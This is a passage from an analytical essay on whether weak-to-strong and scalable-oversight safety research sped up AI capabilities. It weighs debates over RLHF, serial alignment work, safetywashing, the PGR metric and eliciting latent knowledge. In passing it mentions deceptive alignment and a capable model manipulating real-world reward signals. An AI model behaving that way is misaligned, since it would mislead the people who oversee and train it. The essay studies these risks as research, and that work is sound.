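Two people should grade every paper separately, because telling a source from a resemblance is partly a matter of judgement. If most citations are background, the graders would often agree by chance, so their raw agreement would be misleading. Suppose they agree on 85% of papers but would agree on 60% by chance. Correcting for chance, as Goel and colleagues do when measuring how similar two models' mistakes are, gives an agreement of (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63, which would leave a good deal of room for dispute about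 individual papers.

The study would also need a comparison group, such as machine-learning papers from late 2023 with no safety aim and a similar number of citations. If 10% of the citations to a safety paper credit it with a method, that share could be high or low, depending on the share for the comparison papers.

None of this would cover work that companies keep private. To study that work, researchers would have to interview the people who built the models, ideally asking where an idea came from before mentioning any paper. They could then compare the answers with dated internal documents, since people may misremember where they first came across an idea.

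## Did the safety research speed up capability work, and does that count against it?

Whether safety researchers' publications brought weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard methods to developers sooner is a factual question, separate from whether the research was worth doing. Research that sped up capability work could still be worth it if it made later systems much safer, and research could have been a poor use of people's time even if it didn't speed up anything.

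### Would the methods have come as soon anyway?

Burns and colleagues made it easier for other researchers to start working on the subject. Their set-up works with any pair of models and needs no human participants, so experiments are quick. Their measure, PGR, puts different teams' results on one scale, and the name they gave the subject makes related work easy to find. OpenAI's code and grants also helped researchers get started.

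One reason to think the safety research had little effect is that work on self-training and on filtering data with small models came before it. Developers also have commercial reasons to cut labelling costs. Geng and colleagues replaced preference ratings that had cost about $10,000 with a rule that costs nothing, and a company would want that saving even if it had never thought about superhuman AI.

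The two accounts predict different things:

| Evidence | If the influence was large | If it was small | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before 2023 | Few close equivalents | Several | Several |
| Reports on released models | Developers usually credit the research | They rarely do | NVIDIA does, Hugging Face and the Olmo 3 team don't |
| Later research papers | They adopt its measure and terms | They use their own | Several adopt them |
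| The confidence loss, its most distinctive technique | Developers use it | It stays in research papers | Even NVIDIA doesn't mention it |

The research clearly changed how other researchers describe and measure this kind of training. There is much less evidence that it changed what developers do, though closed laboratories may have used it without credit.

The argument that others would have found a method anyway is incomplete without an estimate of when. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that few people work at the frontier of machine learning, so obvious ideas can go unused for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. A small group of people around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and laboratories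 then began training models to do it.

Conjecture adds that progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small early gain has large effects later. This is only partly right. If capability doubles every T months, a one-off gain of a fraction g brings every later level forward by

months gained = T × log₂(1 + g)

If capability doubles every eight months, a 5% gain brings each later level of capability forward by about 17 days. The difference between capability with and without the gain keeps growing, but the time gained stays at 17 days until other people would have found the same method, and then it shrinks. An early gain does more damage than this only if it also speeds up growth, for instance by attracting investment.

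### How large could the effect be?

The most detailed debate about this has been over RLHF, which safety researchers helped develop and OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who led some of that work, defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He expects safety research to contribute only a small part of capability progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up that progress.

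Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He pointed out that no capability-focused laboratory except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, had built its own RLHF pipeline. Christiano replied that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well, and that the team behind ChatGPT would have built something equally good without the earlier safety work.

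Christiano and Habryka ended up closer to agreement than they began. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, so on his figures RLHF accounts for at least four to eight weeks. These are guesses by two people with strong views, but they give a sense of scale. Weak-to-strong research has produced nothing like ChatGPT, so its effect so far is probably well below even Christiano's estimate.

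The field is also tiny. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization. If each costs $500,000 a year, 20 of them cost $10 million, which is at most 0.005% of the $200 billion to $500 billion that Habryka estimated was invested in AI in 2023. Headcount is a poor measure of influence, though, since the 2023 paper had only 12 authors. The estimate also covers a safety research agenda, so it probably leaves out many people who use the methods to raise benchmark scores.

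### Work that has to be done in sequence

People often defend research that has some capability benefit by saying it helps alignment more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research organisation, thinks such work usually does more harm than good, because some alignment research can't be done in parallel.

In his example, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, in which every step depends on the one before it. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If research completes all 900 parallel years but brings AGI forward by two years, only 24 years remain, so the chains can't be finished and the project fails.

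By this standard, weak-to-strong research looks like a bad trade. Soares's rule of thumb is that observing the behaviour of current systems is easy to do in parallel, while developing new concepts is not. Wen and colleagues' AI agents, for example, ran their weak-to-strong experiments side by side. If alignment lacks concepts, more of these experiments won't supply them, and any time lost because of them is a net loss.

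The example is sensitive to its dates, however. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would cost nothing, because the chains would still finish. If it were ten years away, the chains would fail either way. The loss comes only from cases where AGI arrives just after the chains would have finished, so

added chance of failure ≈ chance per year that AGI arrives around then × years lost

If that chance is 3% per year, losing one week adds about 0.06 percentage points and losing 16 weeks adds about 0.9. Even the smaller figure matters to someone who thinks failure means human extinction. But a modest safety benefit could outweigh it, as long as the benefit doesn't depend on the unfinished chains.

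Christiano disagrees about which years matter. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems close to being dangerous, because they can then study the real failures. He therefore thinks losing a month now does less harm than losing one later. Soares expects this late period to last only a few years, which he thinks is too short for several rounds of rethinking, no matter how many people work on the problem.

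AI agents that do research might shorten Soares's chains of problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study by Wen and colleagues, suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of research judgement. So far the evidence comes from a problem with a single score to maximise, and nobody has such a score for the problems in Soares's chains. The agents' best idea also did much better on mathematics (a PGR of 0.94) than on coding (0.47).

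### Is this capability research under another name?

In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, the safety researcher David Krueger raised a different worry, that scalable oversight, or helping people supervise AI systems, looks "mostly like capabilities research". Burns and colleagues treat their approach as different from scalable oversight, because they try to make a model generalize beyond its supervision instead of improving the supervision. But both approaches let developers train models for work that people can't check, which is what Krueger objects to.

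A common motivating example in this research is an AI chief executive. Krueger thinks nobody should build one. He would rather developers train AI to reliably do simpler things, whose results people can judge with ordinary tools, and agree not to go further. If that is the goal, a better method of supervising an AI chief executive mainly helps developers build one sooner.

According to one reply to Krueger, the danger depends on how capable the underlying model is, whatever job it does. On this view, training ever larger models is the main risk, and making a model of fixed size more useful may reduce that risk. This is because developers who can't supervise difficult work will instead train on real-world signals, such as whether a product sells, which a capable model could learn to manipulate. Krueger answered that limits on model size and on tasks are compatible, since both depend on people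 taking the risk seriously enough to cooperate.

The reply works only if more useful models don't lead companies to build larger ones. The debate between Christiano and Habryka about ChatGPT suggests that they do. Both thought its success had increased investment, and they disagreed mainly about how much. Weak-to-strong methods have little of this side effect as long as their gains are small.

Another commenter argued that safety researchers don't need to work on superhuman training methods, because capability researchers will make them a top priority as soon as they become practical. Krueger accepts that "someone else will do it" can justify the research, but he distrusts the argument because one group's choice may eventually change what everyone else considers acceptable.

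If companies would have run the same experiments a little later, the safety researchers did little harm, but they also did little good. They contribute only when they go further than a company would have. Burns and colleagues did this when they put the teacher's answers in the prompt to see whether the student would copy them. Researchers can learn a great deal about a future failure from that experiment, but it doesn't help a developer get a higher score.

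Krueger later added that his main concern was circular reasoning. If someone argues that a system is safe because a safe AI assistant helped supervise it, they are assuming that people already know how to build a safe assistant. Weak-to-strong supervision partly avoids this problem when the first teacher is a person, but the problem returns with bootstrapping, where each model teaches the next. If every step has a 95% chance of preserving what the person intended, ten steps preserve it only about 60% of the time. Even the 95% is hard to justify for models that nobody can check.

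### Does PGR measure safety or capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed settling such disputes by measurement. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They list arguments for and against scalable oversight, including the claim that it is simply the capability research developers will need later, and they call the intuitions on both sides unreliable.

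Their test has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks.
2. Combine them into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum along which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models in the study, this single number captured about 71% of the variation.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark.

Researchers often study scalable oversight with GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. Scores on GPQA had a 78% correlation with general capability, and scores on QuALITY had an 89% correlation. Two ordinary capability benchmarks have an average correlation of about 68% with each other, so these datasets measure little beyond general capability. A benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back, had a correlation of −67%. More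 capable models were more sycophantic, so a developer can't improve this score just by building a larger model.

Ren and colleagues didn't test PGR, but it would probably give a different result. PGR measures how much of the gap between the teacher's score and the student's own ceiling the student closes, so a more capable student doesn't automatically score higher. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and a better base model raises the ceiling from 90% to 96% and the student from 75% to 78%. The student is more accurate, but PGR is still 0.5.

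The 2023 results also show no consistent link between PGR and student size. As students grew, PGR rose on language tasks and fell on chess, while on reward modelling it was low at every size. The reward modelling result weakens the suggestion that developers will get good supervision without extra work as models improve.

For a fixed teacher and student, however, PGR is accuracy on another scale. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is 30 points, raising PGR by 0.1 adds three points of accuracy. PGR is therefore a poor way to tell which of two models is more capable, but any method that improves it for a given pair also makes the student better at the task. Ren and colleagues found a related problem with the Brier score, a measure of prediction error. It can compare ways of calibrating one model, but across different models it mostly reflects accuracy. PGR instead reflects accuracy when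 methods are compared on the same pair.

So PGR might pass their test and still reward capability work. Whether we can learn something specific about safety from an experiment depends more on the task than on PGR. A higher PGR on mathematics problems means better mathematics, while a higher PGR on a test of whether a model tells users things they don't want to hear would mean more honest answers. Larger models did not give more honest answers just by being larger.

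The commercial value of weak-to-strong supervision depends on whether a developer can get correct labels. At a PGR of 1, weak supervision works as well as training on correct labels, so a developer who already has them gains nothing, and one who could buy them saves money. Developers gain most on tasks that nobody can label, which are also the tasks that worry safety researchers.

### Judging research by its effect on each risk

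Some people would drop the labels "safety" and "capability" and ask how a piece of research changes each risk. Better supervision lowers the risk that an AI system pursues the wrong goal because people gave it inaccurate feedback. It also makes AI more profitable, which could bring forward misuse, an arms race between developers, or deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims.

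As a made-up example, a supervision method might cut the risk from bad feedback from 10% to 9%, but raise the risk from misuse by 0.2 percentage points and the risk from racing by 0.3. If the risks add up, the method lowers total risk by half a point. If the two increases were twice as large, the benefit would disappear. Nobody can estimate such changes to within a few tenths of a point, so people can easily reach whatever answer suits their work.

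Anyone who calls a method "safety research" has implicitly estimated that it reduces risk overall. Considering each risk separately at least shows where two people disagree. It also makes it easier to notice when a method reduces a risk but has side effects that make the same risk arrive sooner.

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a forum post, treats RLHF as both an alignment method and a capability method, and criticises it for offering too little alignment for the acceleration it causes. A ratio improves on a yes-or-no label, but it can still mislead. The project in Soares's example fails even though its research achieves 900 person-years of alignment work for two years of acceleration, which sounds like an excellent ratio.

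*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* explains why no fixed ratio can work. It compares research to a game in which each technology helps unlock others, so the value of a discovery depends on what it leads to and what people already have. A method for drawing out a model's knowledge is worth more if someone can check the answers. If no one can, the method may mostly give developers a more useful product.

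### The case for drawing out what models know

Burns and colleagues count near-term usefulness as an advantage. If weak supervision could align GPT-4, developers would have a reason to adopt it long before they needed it, and problems would appear while mistakes would still do little harm. It is also easier to get companies to use a safety method that doesn't reduce performance.

Elicitation is also the safety goal of "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", which connects it to the earlier problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check. A model that writes complicated code probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If weak supervision could bring that out, people could build a reward model or safety classifier better than any human judge and use it to train other systems.

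Christiano makes a related argument in his defence of RLHF. If researchers leave abilities hidden, people will underestimate AI for longer, and progress will be more abrupt when someone finds those abilities. Such unused ability is usually called an overhang. Drawing it out early gives everyone more time to react.

Conjecture rejects this because, in practice, removing an overhang is the same as discovering a capability. Once a technique is public, developers train the next model to use it. Also, nobody can say in advance which abilities are safe to draw out, since a technique that is harmless with one model may be dangerous with its successor.

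Conjecture's argument is more convincing for published training methods. W2SR drew out abilities that the student model largely had already, but anyone can now use the method to build a better reasoning model. The overhang argument is stronger for private testing. Before releasing a model, a laboratory can elicit as much capability as possible to learn how people might misuse it, without publishing the elicitation methods. That would give regulators and the laboratory some warning, though the public would learn less.

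### What the disagreement turns on

The capability effect seems small today partly because the methods don't yet work well on large models, so it could grow if they improve. Wen and colleagues expect a general solution to "unlock bootstrapping" on problems whose results are hard to grade. Anthropic gives the example of training AI agents to plan research projects, and argues that alignment research depends more on such vague tasks than capability research does. But capability researchers also have to choose promising projects and interpret messy results, so a method that taught AI to do this would help them too.

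The side effects would therefore be largest if the safety research succeeded. Someone who defends the research by pointing to its small effect on capability so far is partly relying on its failures. A better defence would be that once the methods start to work, supervision will improve before, or at least at the same time as, the more capable systems that need it arrive.

It also matters who benefits first. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that researchers have to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. For now, cheap labels probably help universities and small companies most, because leading laboratories can afford good ones. If the methods start to work on tasks that nobody can label, the leading laboratories would gain most, because they have the strongest models to draw abilities out of.

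Researchers could share sensitive findings first with groups that work on reducing risk. That would delay commercial use, but fewer outsiders could check the results. Wen and colleagues' published account of their failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is useful to safety researchers because it gives them reason not to trust a high PGR on small models.

The hardest point to settle is whether drawing out a model's abilities makes it easier or harder to oversee. The same training can improve both a model that writes code and a model that reviews it. Suppose the code contains 100 serious faults and the reviewer catches 60, so 40 get through. If better elicitation raises the catch rate to 80%, only 20 get through. But if it also leads people to have AI write three times as much code, with faults at the same rate, there are 300 faults and 60 get through, more than the original 40.

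Oversight becomes easier only if judgement improves faster than the amount and difficulty of the work that needs judging. The 2023 experiments were discouraging because weak supervision recovered much less of the performance gap on predicting what people prefer than on ordinary language questions. Later results are more encouraging. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, labels the model chose itself produced a better judge of chat responses than labels from individual human annotators did. But that judge, too, can be used either to catch a model's mistakes or to train a more capable model.
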